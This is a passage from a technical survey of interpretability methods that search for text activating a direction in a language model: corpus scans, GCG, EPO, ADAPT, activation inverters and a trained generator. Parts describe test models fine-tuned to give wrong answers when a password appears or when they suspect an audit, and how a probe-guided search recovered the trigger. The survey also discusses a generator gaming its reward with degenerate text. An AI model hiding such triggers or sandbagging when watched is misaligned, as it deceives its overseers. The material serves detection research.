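A token near the start of a window has little text before it, so scans with short windows can miss properties that depend on longer context. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) scanned 10 million tokens of web text with an SAE that had 131,000 features. They found that 15% of the features never activated with 256-token windows, compared with 5% with 1,024-token windows. The choice of corpus mattered even more. With text from the Pile, which was closer to the SAE's training data, only 1% of the features never activated, even with 256-token windows.

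Short windows have an advantage too, because a person can read everything that produced the score. If a token scores highly because of something 800 tokens earlier, a short excerpt around it won't reproduce the score. In *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by running every 64-token window on its own. They scanned 10 million tokens with Qwen3.6-27B, an open model with a 5,120-dimensional residual stream.

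They also overlapped the windows, starting a new one every 16 tokens. The scan therefore scored most tokens in four different contexts, at least one of which included 48 or more earlier tokens. (The main text gives the spacing as 32 tokens, but the number of windows, 595,404, fits only the 16 given in the appendix.) Because of the overlap, the model has to process 38 million positions to cover 10 million tokens.

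Overlapping windows can also fill several places on a list with the same passage. Gerstner and Schütze prevent this by allowing each text only once per list, but a press release that appears on 16 websites can still take all 16 places. To catch such copies, a researcher has to compare the texts, for example by counting the short token sequences they share.

A corpus should cover the kinds of text the model handles. Choi and colleagues combined 10 billion tokens of web text with a million chatbot conversations, because their model had trained on web text before becoming a chat model. Many scans are far smaller. A page on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, uses 36,864 prompts of 128 tokens each, or 4.7 million tokens. If a property occurs on average once in 10 million tokens, a scan of that size has a 62% chance of missing it.

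Cleaning the corpus can also remove relevant inputs. *Circuit Insights* (2025) describes scans of up to 2.3 billion tokens that left out the shortest and longest 5% of sentences. Many of the excluded sentences were single words or characters, and removing them makes the top examples easier to read.

### How the best score grows with the corpus

De Schamphelaere and colleagues measured how much a larger scan helps. Their targets were 486 activations from documents outside the scanned corpus, all from layer 42. They used a centred score, which is the cosine after subtracting a fixed average activation μ from both vectors. For a target activation v and a window x with activations h_t,

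score(v, x) = the maximum over t of cos(v − μ, h_t − μ)

For each target they kept the window with the highest score, then averaged these scores over the targets.

| Tokens scanned | Mean best centred cosine | Angle to target |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 million | 0.497 | 60.2° |
| 2.5 million | 0.522 | 58.6° |
| 5 million | 0.546 | 56.9° |
| 10 million | 0.572 | 55.1° |

Each doubling of the number of tokens adds about 0.025 to the cosine. At that rate, reaching 0.8 would take nine more doublings, to about 5 billion tokens. De Schamphelaere and colleagues did not extrapolate beyond 10 million tokens, and the growth has to slow eventually because a cosine can't exceed 1.

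Still, the score grows faster than chance alone would explain. It rose by 15% in the scan, while going from 1.25 million to 10 million independent draws from a normal distribution raises the expected maximum by about 8%. This is probably because a larger corpus is more likely to include a passage that shares the topic or phrasing of the target's source, and such passages score far above the rest.

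These targets are easier than arbitrary directions because some text is known to have produced each of them. In a separate scan of 320 million tokens, the best plain cosine with a random direction averaged 0.065 over 16 directions. With the same number of independent, randomly oriented activations, the best cosine would have averaged about 0.08. Real activations probably do worse because they share a large mean, which is not subtracted before the plain cosine is computed.

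The same scan covered 16 directions along which adapters (small modules added by fine-tuning) write to the residual stream. Scanning 16 times as much text raised the best cosine similarity with these directions from 0.081 to 0.088. This 9% increase is almost exactly what chance would produce, so there is no sign that the larger corpus contained passages especially suited to these directions.

### Other languages and near-copies

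For targets from other languages or program code, the choice of corpus matters much more than its size. With Thai targets, the best window from 10 million tokens of English had a mean centred cosine of 0.42, compared with 0.79 for the same amount of Thai. At a gain of 0.025 per doubling, the English corpus would have to be more than 20,000 times larger to make up the difference. With Python targets, the mean was 0.45 for the English corpus and 0.67 for a Python one.

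Part of this gap may come from the scoring, because De Schamphelaere and colleagues subtracted the same English average in every domain. If the average Thai activation differs from the English one, that difference remains in every Thai activation after centring and raises the cosine between any two Thai texts, even if they have nothing else in common.

A scan can also score well by finding a copy of the text that produced the target. De Schamphelaere and colleagues kept the target documents out of the scanned corpus, but the same passage can appear in more than one document. To see how often this happened, they searched the corpus for exact copies of the text ending at each target, using up to 64 tokens. The problem was worst for Lean and Isabelle, two languages for writing proofs that a computer can check.

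| Domain | Targets whose preceding text appears word for word in the corpus |
|---|---|
| Isabelle | 37.7% |
| Lean | 30.7% |
| C | 11.5% |
| Python | 6.3% |
| Thai | 2.0% |
| English web text | 0.4% |

When a window contains the same preceding text as the target, the model computes a very similar activation, so a high score reflects only repeated text in the corpus. Lean and Isabelle were also the domains where the scan did best relative to the study's trained generator, a language model that writes text for a given direction. Copying may explain part of that advantage, but De Schamphelaere and colleagues did not repeat the comparison without the copied targets. Copying is unlikely to explain why the scan also beat the generator in Hindi and Thai, where copies were rare.

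Near-copies are mainly a problem when the direction comes from the activation of a particular text, because a random direction has no source text to copy.

### What a scan costs

Thompson and colleagues point out that many directions can share the compute used for a single scan, while prompt optimisation must be run again for each new direction. Timings from the Qwen3.6-27B study can be used to estimate how many directions are needed before a scan is faster. The 10-million-token scan took about 3,200 seconds (54 minutes) on an H200, a data-centre GPU, or 6.3 seconds for each of its 512 targets. The study also ran two methods that improve a prompt token by token. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) took 274.5 seconds per target, and Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), the method of Thompson and colleagues, took 932.

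| Directions | Scan of 10 million tokens | GCG | EPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 GPU-hours | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.31 | 1.04 |
| 12 | 0.9 | 0.92 | 3.1 |
| 512 | 0.9 | 39 | 133 |

For a single direction, GCG uses about a twelfth of the compute that the scan does. The scan starts to use less compute than EPO at 4 directions and less than GCG at 12. For hundreds of thousands of directions, only a scan is practical. EPO took 200 seconds per run on Pythia-12B. At that rate, searching separately for the positive and negative extremes of every neuron that Choi and colleagues covered would take almost six years on one GPU.

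A larger scan must cover more directions to justify its GPU time. The 320-million-token scan took 49,200 GPU-seconds, or nearly 14 GPU-hours. Divided among 176 directions, this came to 280 GPU-seconds each, about the same as one GCG run, but scanning for only one of those directions would still take the full 14 GPU-hours. The trained generator took 1.1 GPU-seconds to write 16 texts for a direction, excluding training time.

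Testing a new direction after the scan has finished requires running the model over the corpus again, because the program has already discarded the activations. Storing them would avoid another run, but the activations from just one layer of one model fill 3.3 terabytes (320 million positions × 5,120 dimensions × 2 bytes per number). A disk that reads 3 gigabytes per second could go through them in about 18 minutes, so storage makes sense for a researcher who expects to keep testing new directions at the same layer.

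Storing feature strengths from a learned dictionary takes much less space than storing full activations, because only a few features are active at any token and the zeros can be left out. *Circuit Insights* reports about 12 gigabytes per layer for 24 million tokens, or about 500 bytes per token. A full activation in Qwen3.6-27B takes 10,240 bytes. But a dictionary reconstructs activations only approximately, so the stored strengths can't give the exact projection onto a new direction.

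## Writing inputs for a direction: token optimisation and trained generators

A corpus scan can only return text that already exists. Two other methods write new text for the direction. Token optimisation changes a prompt one token at a time to raise its score, while a trained generator takes the direction as input and writes a whole text to match it.

### From images to text

Token optimisation grew out of a method for finding what a unit in an image network responds to. With the network's weights frozen, a researcher starts with a random image, calculates how the unit's activation changes with each pixel, and shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that increases it. After many steps, the image activates the unit strongly. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) compares this with ordinary training, which uses the same kind of gradient to adjust the network's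 weights rather than its input. The search can stop at a local maximum, where no small change helps even though a very different image would activate the unit more.

Text doesn't allow small changes. Bäuerle and Wexler (2020) point out in *What does BERT dream of?* that nothing meaningful lies between the words "green" and "red". A researcher could instead run gradient ascent on the embeddings, which are continuous, but must then convert the optimised vectors back into tokens. When Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) tried this on a small recurrent network in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, the optimised vectors had an average cosine of only 0.24 with the nearest real word. Replacing each vector with that word lost so much activation that the method couldn't compete with a corpus search.

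They had more success with a method that forces the input towards real words as the search proceeds. Each position holds a set of positive weights over the vocabulary that add up to 1, and the network receives the weighted average of the word embeddings. The weights are

softmax((log p + g) / τ)

where p is the current probability of each word, g is random noise from a Gumbel distribution, and τ is a temperature that falls during the search. With two words at probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 and no noise, a temperature of 1 gives weights of 0.6 and 0.4, while a temperature of 0.1 gives about 0.98 and 0.02. The noise makes the favoured word a random draw from p, so the search doesn't always settle on the same one.

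This Gumbel-softmax method found five-word inputs that activated neurons more strongly than any of the network's 566,435 training captions. For one neuron that predicted the word "race", the caption that activated it most was about horses, while the optimised input combined words for horse riding and motorcycles. Poerner and colleagues had predicted this kind of gap, because a neuron may respond to two topics that rarely appear together in a corpus.

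The method was unreliable on BERT, a much larger transformer from Google. Bäuerle and Wexler started each search from one of the ten best sentences in a corpus, and often ended with a lower activation than they started with. To find out why, they allowed only one word to change. For one neuron the best word was "hands", but the search reduced its weight to almost nothing early on and could not bring it back as the temperature fell. By the end, the search could choose only among three word fragments, none of which activated the neuron much. In another case the best word was "for", but the words with the most similar embeddings had little effect, so the gradient gave little guidance towards it.

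The same procedure was fairly good at recovering a sentence from all of a layer's activations, especially in early layers, so Bäuerle and Wexler concluded that it had no major conceptual flaw. Recovery is probably easier because the search has a whole layer of numbers to match, and each gives some information about the words. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) optimised a one-word input for each of 924 single neurons, taking 5,000 steps per neuron. The optimised inputs generally did not correspond to words.

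### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids the problem by searching only over real prompts. It uses the gradient to pick out token swaps that might help, then runs the model to see which ones do.

*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) explains how a token can have a gradient. Looking up row i of the embedding matrix W gives the same result as multiplying W by a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in position i and zeros everywhere else. Unlike the lookup, the multiplication has a derivative, so a backward pass can calculate how the score would change if any entry of the one-hot vector increased slightly.

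Let g be the gradient of the score with respect to the embedding at one position. If w_i is the embedding of the current token and w_j that of a possible replacement, then

estimated change in score = (w_j − w_i) · g

Suppose embeddings have two dimensions, the current token is at (1, 0) and the gradient is (0.5, 2). A replacement at (2, 1) has an estimated change of 1 × 0.5 + 1 × 2 = 2.5, and one at (3, −1) has an estimated change of 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 2 = −1. For a 12-token prompt and a vocabulary of 50,000, one backward pass gives all 600,000 estimates.

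Each iteration of GCG has four steps:

1. Run the model on the current prompt and calculate the gradient of the score for every possible token at every position.
2. At each position, shortlist the k tokens with the best estimates.
3. Create a batch of new prompts, each with one token replaced. Choose the position at random, and the new token at random from that position's shortlist.
4. Run the model on all the new prompts and keep the one with the highest score.

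A search along a residual-stream direction can score each input by its activation's projection onto that direction, or its cosine with it, at the chosen layer. Swapping a single token can change an activation substantially. For a neuron in layer 27 of Pythia-12B, Thompson and colleagues report an activation of −0.11 on the prompt "wont get it. I think Jace is the best." Replacing the final full stop with "m" raises the activation to 2.27.

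The estimate would be exact for a tiny change in the embedding, but a swap replaces the embedding with a different one. Cardoso and colleagues tested how much this matters using 50 SAE features from Gemma 2 2B. They replayed earlier GCG searches and, for each prompt along the way, drew 64 swaps from the 1,024 tokens with the best estimates and another 64 from the model's own next-token predictions. Among the 1,024 tokens, a token's rank hardly affected its chance of raising the score, although the largest gains came disproportionately from the highest ranks. Many useful swaps from the model's predictions had poor estimates, and the useful swaps with the worst estimates were mostly punctuation and formatting tokens.

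GCG therefore depends heavily on step 4, because most of its guesses are only slightly informative. The shortlist is still a useful filter. When Cardoso and colleagues drew swaps from the whole vocabulary, tokens with better estimates produced more improvements.

The final result also depends on chance. When Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG several times from the same starting prompt, the median gap between the best and worst final activations was 20% of the feature's highest known activation on corpus text. Starting from text written by a language model gave better results than starting from random tokens in 62% of cases.

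### Evolutionary Prompt Optimization

GCG prompts are usually gibberish, because nothing in the score rewards readable text. Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), the method that Thompson and colleagues developed for their Pythia-12B experiments, adds a penalty for this. For a prompt t with score f(t), it maximises

L(t) = f(t) − λ × (mean cross-entropy of t)

Thompson and colleagues used Pythia-12B to calculate both the cross-entropy and the score. A different model can supply the cross-entropy if it uses the same tokens. The team found that larger models led to prompts that were easier to understand.

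The weight λ sets how much fluency counts relative to score. For one neuron, EPO found a prompt with an activation of 7.34 and a cross-entropy of 3.48, and another with an activation of 10.16 and a cross-entropy of 8.16. The second prompt's activation is 2.82 higher and its cross-entropy is 4.68 higher, so it has the higher L only if λ is below 2.82 / 4.68 = 0.60.

No single value of λ suits every feature, so EPO searches with several at once, keeping a population of prompts with one for each value. Thompson and colleagues used eight values with equal ratios between neighbours (roughly 0.1, 0.19, 0.37, 0.72, 1.4, 2.7, 5.2 and 10). With the two prompts above, EPO would keep the less fluent one for the three smallest values and the more fluent one for the other five.

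Each EPO iteration starts like GCG. For each prompt in the population, EPO calculates the gradient of L, including the fluency penalty, shortlists the best tokens at each position and creates children that each have one token replaced. It then pools the children of all eight prompts and, for each λ, selects the child with the highest L. One child can fill several places in the population, and performance was substantially worse when Thompson and colleagues did not allow this. GCG is the special case with a population of one and λ = 0.

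| Setting | Value in the Pythia-12B experiments |
|---|---|
| Prompt length | 12 tokens, random at the start |
| Iterations | 300 |
| Population | 8 prompts |
| Children per prompt | 32 |
| Shortlist per position | 512 tokens |
| Restart | every 30 iterations |
| λ used in a restart | random, between 0.667 and 6 |

With these settings, each prompt has 12 × 512 = 6,144 shortlisted swaps, and EPO tries 32 of them (about 0.5%). A full run tests 300 × 8 × 32 = 76,800 prompts.

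EPO uses restarts because the search often gets stuck. Every 30 iterations, it draws a random λ, keeps the prompt with the highest L for that value and discards the other seven. This makes the population much worse at first, but Thompson and colleagues report that it is typically substantially better at every level of fluency within 10 iterations.

The output is a Pareto frontier, a set of prompts for which no other prompt found has both a higher score and a lower cross-entropy. The researcher can read these prompts in order, from fluent ones with modest scores to gibberish with high scores.

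Thompson and colleagues did not tune these settings systematically, and they warn that poor choices can stop EPO from producing fluent text. In their experience, a shorter shortlist makes the search converge faster but gives much less fluent prompts. The scale of λ also has to match the scale of the score. De Schamphelaere and colleagues ran EPO with a cosine score and λ values of 0.1, 0.19 and 0.37. A cosine cannot exceed 1, and even at λ = 0.1, a prompt whose cross-entropy is 5 higher needs a cosine 0.5 higher to rank equally. The same λ values therefore put far more weight on fluency in their experiments than in the Pythia-12B experiments.

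### The "example" neuron

Thompson and colleagues studied one MLP neuron in detail, neuron 5 in layer 10 of Pythia-12B (L10.N5). The search works the same way for a neuron as for a direction in the residual stream. They ran EPO 60 times from different random prompts.

Almost every prompt that raised the neuron's activation above 5 contained a phrase for introducing an example, such as "for example", "i.e.", "eg" or the Spanish "ejemplo". The neuron also responded to misspellings, including "exmaple", which a corpus scan would need a large dataset to find. Some of the strongest prompts combined several such phrases in ways hardly anyone would write, such as "ie for example" and "so for eged example".

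| Phrase in the prompt | Cross-entropy | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| "so for example" | 3.48 | 7.34 |
| "ie example, if" | 3.81 | 6.71 |
| "Exsample" | 3.89 | 5.04 |
| "For exampl," | 6.85 | 8.06 |
| "for EX'd example" | 7.25 | 8.85 |
| "so for example" (in a different prompt) | 7.68 | 10.13 |
| "example f.ie." | 8.02 | 7.43 |

Thompson and colleagues interpret the stacked phrases as evidence that the neuron responds to several phrases, and more strongly when more than one is present. The prompt containing "example f.ie." probably activates circuitry that responds to both "example" and "i.e.". Ordinary text could hardly have suggested this hypothesis.

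The phrases don't fully explain the neuron's activation. Two of the prompts end in the same words, "so for example", but one has an activation of 7.34 and the other 10.13, so the text before the phrase must account for the difference. "Percent" or "percentage" appears in three of the 14 prompts that Thompson and colleagues list for this neuron. The neuron may respond most to examples of numerical settings, but three prompts are weak evidence for this.

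Across the 60 runs, each run's highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, and its highest among prompts with a cross-entropy below 5 ranged from 0 to 8.6. L10.N5 is polysemantic, and many unrelated prompts produce activations of up to 5, so a single EPO run could have yielded only the 2.4 prompt and no sign of the neuron's main theme. At about 200 seconds per run, 60 runs take 3.3 GPU-hours, which is a lot for one neuron.

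More runs don't always reveal a common theme among the prompts. Thompson and colleagues could not find one for neuron 1000 in layer 3, even at the highest activations. The best prompts included words such as "modules" and "subsystem", list markers such as "1:", and the word "depending".

To check which parts of a prompt matter, they replaced the token at each position with 32 alternatives chosen by gradient and measured how far the activation fell. If every replacement causes a large drop, the neuron's activation depends on that exact token. If only some do, other tokens in that position can also keep the activation high.

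### Escaping local optima

EPO and GCG change one token at a time, so they have difficulty finding improvements that need two changes at once. Thompson and colleagues give the example of replacing a word made of two tokens. Changing either token alone produces nonsense, which raises the cross-entropy and may not raise the score, so the search never reaches the new word.

In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) show the problem in models they fine-tuned to answer science questions incorrectly whenever the prompt contained a password. Their searches tried to recover the password by making wrong answers more likely. EPO found a one-token password in 5.1% of cases and GCG in 2.5%, but neither found a password of two or three tokens. Part of a password has no effect on the answers, so single-token swaps show no progress until the password is complete.

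ContextBench contains 715 tasks. In 205 of them, the goal is to write text that activates a particular SAE feature in Gemma 2 2B or a Llama model. In another 500, the goal is to change a sentence in a short story so that a different word is likely to follow. The other ten involve models with hidden triggers. Graham and colleagues also introduced two versions of EPO that can change many tokens at once.

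EPO-Assist sends the current population of prompts to GPT-4o every 50 iterations, and GPT-4o writes variations on them. These variations join the population, and EPO continues. GPT-4o is not told what the feature represents, so it has to infer a pattern from the prompts EPO has already found.

EPO-Inpainting instead uses LLaDA, a language model that fills in missing tokens using the text on both sides of the gap. Every 15 iterations, it keeps the 25% of tokens with the highest activations and a random quarter of the rest. LLaDA then rewrites the remaining 56% or so. This keeps the tokens responsible for the score and makes the text around them more natural.

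Both versions improved modestly on plain EPO. Among prompts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, EPO-Inpainting reached a higher activation than plain EPO on 60% of the SAE features and a lower one on 37%. For EPO-Assist, the figures were 57% and 38%. The prompts were sometimes useful for correcting existing descriptions of features. One feature's top corpus examples suggested that it responded to recent celebrities, but the searches found stronger activations with famous people from the past. Another feature, whose published description was misleading, mostly responded to the number "1".

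The searches also found shortcuts. In one story, economists judge a politician's healthcare plan, and the task was to make "rash" a more likely verdict than "sound". EPO added "shingles" and "fever", which made "rash" likely in its medical sense. When Thompson and colleagues searched for prompts that would make "dog" the next token, they had to ban prompts containing "dog" because the search often just repeated the word.

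Scoring an internal direction can work better than scoring the output. One model in ContextBench gave wrong answers when the prompt suggested it was being audited. EPO found no suitable prompts when it maximised the probability of wrong answers. Graham and colleagues then trained a linear probe to detect the trigger and ran EPO along the probe's direction. The resulting prompts caused wrong answers almost every time. However, training the probe required examples of the trigger, so this method cannot discover an unknown one.

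#### ADAPT

Cardoso and colleagues focused on where to start the search and how to keep multiple candidates as it proceeds. Their method, ADAPT, begins with a beam search that starts from single tokens, extends them with tokens to which the model assigns high probability, and keeps the best prompts at each length.

ADAPT scores the last token of the prompt, which causes a problem if the search only adds tokens at the end. If a feature responds only to "foo", the search has to add another "foo" each time to keep its score, and ends with "foo foo foo". ADAPT therefore also inserts tokens in the middle, which can improve the context while keeping "foo" last.

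ADAPT then optimises the best prompts for 25 iterations. Each iteration uses either GCG swaps or swaps drawn from the model's own predictions, with equal probability. The model's predictions can include useful tokens that the gradient misses. ADAPT divides its ten prompts into three groups that start from separate beam searches. Each group always keeps its two best prompts, and the four remaining places go to whichever prompts have improved most. This prevents minor variations of one prompt from taking over the population. The fluency penalty starts small and increases during the run, so it doesn't restrict the early search.

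Across 486 SAE features from six layers of Gemma 2 2B, ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG on 70.4% of features, EPO on 78.6%, and pure beam search on 84.0%. GCG did better than beam search in the early layers and slightly worse in the last ones, so it makes sense that combining them gives more even performance across layers.

EPO beat GCG on 92.4% of features in ContextBench, but GCG beat EPO on 63.2% in the ADAPT experiments, largely because the two studies compared the methods differently. Graham and colleagues counted only prompts within the fluency limits, which excluded most of GCG's output. Cardoso and colleagues compared raw activations and gave GCG six independent searches, while EPO's six prompts shared one population and tended to become variations of each other.

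Cardoso and colleagues doubt that fluency matters much for interpretation. Adding a fluency penalty to GCG lowered its activations, and larger penalties lowered them more. Three raters, including one author, judged how clearly prompts for 60 features showed each feature's pattern. GCG's ratings were about the same with a penalty of λ = 1 as without one, while ADAPT's were significantly better. For plain GCG, ratings rose with activation (a correlation of 0.645), and prompts that activated the feature more than the best corpus example were almost always interpretable. However, the researchers had already written explanations for these SAE features, so a high score on a random direction might not come with a readable pattern.

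ADAPT can also search along two directions at once. Maximising the sum of two activations could favour one and ignore the other, so Cardoso and colleagues used a formula that rewards balance:

combined score = (a^0.1 + b^0.1)^10

Two activations of 4 give 4,096, while activations of 8 and 0 give only 8. For a feature about Marvel films and another about magnets, the search produced a prompt containing "Stark magnet", after the Marvel character Tony Stark. Some pairs of features were impossible to activate together, for example when each needed a different token in the same position.

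### Activation inverters

Token optimisation runs a new search for every direction, while a trained generator does most of its computation in advance, by learning from many examples how activations relate to text.

The first such generators for language models were activation inverters, which take an activation and generate texts that might have produced it. In *InversionView*, Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024) ran the model under study on many inputs, recorded its activations, and trained a two-layer transformer to predict each input from its activation.

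An activation doesn't preserve everything about its input, so several inputs may fit. If it records only that the subject of a sentence is John, then "John is on leave today" and "John has a cute dog" should both be possible answers. Whatever the possible answers have in common is the information that the activation contains. To make this precise, Huang and colleagues define a set of inputs for each activation z:

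all inputs x for which the distance between f(x) and z is at most ε

where f(x) is the activation that x produces. They generate many texts, adding noise to z for variety, and run each through the original model to see whether it belongs to the set. This removes wrong answers, but it cannot reveal inputs that the generator never writes. In one of their case studies, they checked for such gaps by listing the possible inputs directly. The choice of ε also leaves room for judgement, because they adjusted it until the texts in the set showed a coherent concept.

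One case study used a small transformer that counts how often a given letter appears in a string. For a string with three g's, the activation after the first attention layer encoded the letter clearly but the count only roughly, and some strings with four g's produced nearly the same activation. After the MLP, only strings with three g's were still close enough to match. In the next layer, at the position where the model gives its answer, the matching strings still had a count of three but used different letters. The answer depends only on the count, and by then the letter had largely disappeared from the activation.

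*InverseScope* (Luo, Zhou and Dong, 2025) extended the approach to models with up to 7 billion parameters. Its generator is a copy of GPT-2 Small with extra control layers that feed in the activation. At each position, a control layer compares the generator's hidden state with the activation to get a number between −1 and 1. It then adds a vector computed from the activation, scaled by that number, so the activation can influence some words more than others.

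Luo and colleagues first train the generator to write the kind of text in question, then freeze it and train only the control layers. They add noise to the activations because the generator could otherwise learn to reproduce the single text that produced each activation, instead of the range of texts that produce similar ones. On the outputs of GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads, 3.5% of the generated texts fell outside the permitted distance, compared with 10.2% for InversionView. For the hardest head, the share was 31.7%, compared with 60.5% for InversionView.

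These experiments used narrow kinds of text, such as sentences built from the template "When [A] and [B] went to the store". A generator for arbitrary directions has to cover text in general. It also needs a different training goal, because an inverter is trained to recover the text that produced an activation, and no text produced a random direction or a steering vector.

### A generator for any direction

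De Schamphelaere and colleagues developed the Maximally-Activating Example Metamodel (MAEM), which takes any direction in the residual stream as input. MAEM starts as a copy of the model under study, Qwen3.6-27B, and training adjusts all of its weights. A second copy stays frozen and supplies the scores.

The direction enters through a placeholder token in the prompt. After the second layer of the generator, the program takes the activation r at that token and replaces it with

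r + |r| × v / |v|

where |r| is the length of r. The added vector always has the same length as the activation, so only the direction of v matters. If v is perpendicular to r, the result lies at 45° to each of them. The generator then writes its text as usual, and later tokens can read the direction from the placeholder through attention.

All the directions are defined at layer 42 of the frozen model, but they are injected near the start of the generator, where the same vector may not mean the same thing. An untrained copy of the model makes almost no use of them, so the generator has to learn how to interpret them. When the untrained copy was given directions taken from real activations, its texts had a mean best-of-eight centred cosine of 0.19, compared with 0.18 for texts written with no direction.

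The first stage of training is supervised and uses 8 million pairs of directions and texts. Half of the directions are activations from web text, each paired with the 8 to 64 tokens that produced it. The other half come from an SAE with about 2 million features. Each feature has two directions, one for detecting it (the encoder) and one for rebuilding the activation (the decoder). Both are paired with the corpus passages that activate the feature most. De Schamphelaere and colleagues kept a passage only if the feature still fired when the model read that passage alone. They collected all the pairs automatically, without human labelling.

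This stage teaches the generator to imitate particular passages, but the best corpus passage for a feature may not match its direction very well. The second stage, reinforcement learning, rewards the match itself. At each step, the generator receives 2,048 directions and writes eight texts for each. The frozen model reads every text, without any injection, and the reward is

the highest cosine with v over the last 16 tokens − 0.00025 × (number of tokens beyond the first 8)

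The program subtracts the average reward of the eight texts written for the same direction from each text's reward. If the average is 0.40, training makes a text with a reward of 0.50 more likely and one with a reward of 0.30 less likely. The reward uses the plain cosine, part of which comes from the mean activation that all texts share. That part is about the same for all eight texts, so the subtraction also cancels most of it.

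Reinforcement learning lasted 300 steps, or about 4.9 million texts for some 614,000 directions. Half of the directions were activations and half were SAE directions. Neither stage included random directions, so the generator was not trained on directions unrelated to the model's data.

In one published example, the target was the activation at the word "In", after a sentence about how necessary context is in a writing project. The generator wrote "Context is fundamental when writing any such paper. In", with a centred cosine of 0.92. EPO's best attempt began a sentence with "In literature", had a cosine of 0.61, and did not mention context. De Schamphelaere and colleagues give 16 of the generator's texts for four such targets, and all 16 repeat the last word of the source. The current token probably accounts for a large part of these scores.

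### Checking the text, and gaming the reward

Anyone with the frozen model can check a MAEM text by running the model on it and calculating the cosine. De Schamphelaere and colleagues see this as MAEM's main advantage over models that describe an activation in words. If such a model describes an activation as "about financial crises", a person or another model has to judge whether that is true. A natural-language autoencoder, one of the methods they compare, is trained to write descriptions from which a second model can reconstruct the activation. It can therefore learn to write text that helps with reconstruction even if the text describes the activation poorly, whereas MAEM's reward involves no second learned model.

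The check shows that a text activates the direction, but not that it does so for a typical reason. De Schamphelaere and colleagues acknowledge that the generator could find degenerate text that happens to align with v. Such text would also pass the check, because the check and the reward measure almost the same thing.

The reward depends on the best single token among the last 16, so one unusual token could earn a high reward while the rest of the text has nothing to do with the direction. The length penalty discourages padding only weakly, since 100 extra tokens lower the reward by 0.025. Unlike many reinforcement-learning setups, this one does not penalise the model for drifting too far from its original behaviour, and it has no separate reward for fluency. It also does not reward variety, so the generator can write eight versions of the same text. Its texts were less varied than the top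 passages from a corpus.

The generator's texts show no sign of gibberish so far. Gemma-4-31B, which was not used in training, assigned them slightly higher probability than the passages whose activations they were meant to match. It probably helps that the generator already had a strong tendency to write normal text before reinforcement learning, and 300 steps may be too few to remove it. De Schamphelaere and colleagues have not tested how much more training it would take to degrade the text. The fluency test also used activations from real passages, so a fluent text that produces each activation certainly exists. For a random direction, the texts with the highest cosine may all be strange.

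The token-replacement test that Thompson and colleagues used on Pythia-12B neurons could expose some of these shortcuts. A text that scores highly because of its topic should keep most of its score when a researcher swaps individual words for others that fit the topic. If the score comes from one odd token, replacing that token will remove most of it, and replacing other tokens will make little difference.

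## Controlled comparisons of the search methods

Two studies have run several of these methods on the same residual-stream directions. Thompson and colleagues compared random prompts, a corpus scan and EPO on random directions in Pythia-12B. De Schamphelaere and colleagues compared a corpus scan with GCG, EPO and their trained generator, MAEM, in Qwen3.6-27B, mostly on activations from real text. EPO scored higher than the corpus scan in the Pythia study and much lower in the Qwen study.

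### Random directions in Pythia-12B

Thompson and colleagues drew 50 random directions at each of seven layers (4, 8, 12, 16, 20, 24 and 28), which gave 350 search problems. For a prompt t with activation x(t) at the chosen layer, each method looked for the highest alignment

a(t) = ((x(t) − μ) / σ) · v

where v is the random direction, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the activations at that layer. They then converted each alignment into a z-score,

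z = (a − m) / s

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the alignment over 1,024 random prompts. Every direction at every layer has its own m and s. If m is 0.2 and s is 1.1, an alignment of 8.45 gives a z-score of 7.5. If s is 2 instead, the same alignment gives only 4.1.

The methods searched very different amounts of text. The random prompts contained about 12,000 tokens in total, and the corpus scan covered 100 million tokens of the Pile. With its usual settings, EPO tests 76,800 prompts of 12 tokens per run, or about 920,000 tokens. If scores were normally distributed and EPO chose its prompts at random, its best score would be about 4.3 standard deviations above the mean. That is higher than the 3.2 expected from the random prompts but lower than the 5.7 expected from a scan of 100 million independent draws.

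EPO reached the highest scores of the three methods when fluency was not limited, and the random prompts never scored very high. Thompson and colleagues present the scores as plots. But to illustrate how much more efficient EPO is than random sampling, they write that reaching 7.5 standard deviations by drawing from a normal distribution would take "around one trillion draws". This is too low. The chance of exceeding 7.5 is about 3.2 × 10^-14, so one success takes about 30 trillion draws on average, and a trillion draws would be enough only for a score of about 7.0. The error doesn't hurt their argument, since random sampling is even less efficient by the correct figure.

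EPO lost its advantage over the corpus scan when its prompts had to be fluent. Its prompts with a cross-entropy below 6 scored slightly lower than the scan's passages, although the two distributions were broadly similar. A cross-entropy of 6 is about two standard deviations above the average for 12-token slices of the Pile. Thompson and colleagues applied this limit only to EPO because they considered corpus text ordinary by definition. But if cross-entropy is roughly normally distributed, about 2% of Pile slices also exceed 6, and the passages with the most extreme activations may be stranger than average. The scan could therefore keep passages that would have been excluded if EPO had produced them.

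They also measured how much EPO's score drops when the prompt must be fluent. For each direction, they picked the most fluent prompt whose score was within a set distance of the best. When that distance was three standard deviations, the cross-entropies of these prompts were distributed much like those of the Pile. So if EPO's best prompt for a direction scored 7.5, EPO would typically also find one that scored at least 4.5 and was about as predictable as ordinary text.

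EPO could move the activation at all seven layers, but its scores were substantially lower in the middle ones. The best prompts may push the activation less far at those layers, or random prompts may vary more along the same directions, which increases s and lowers every z-score. The z-scores alone can't distinguish between these explanations. The layer-by-layer results also cover only EPO, so they don't show whether the corpus scan scored lower in the middle layers too.

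The experiment measured how far each method could push the activation. Thompson and colleagues did not test whether the best prompts for a direction shared a meaning, so the high scores are not evidence that random directions represent anything.

### Real activations in Qwen3.6-27B

De Schamphelaere and colleagues compared the methods on the same 486 real activations they had used to measure the corpus scan, but ran GCG and EPO on only the first 64 because these searches are slow. The score is again the highest centred cosine at any token in the text.

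| Method | Mean score, 486 targets | Mean score, 64 targets | GPU-seconds per target |
|---|---|---|---|
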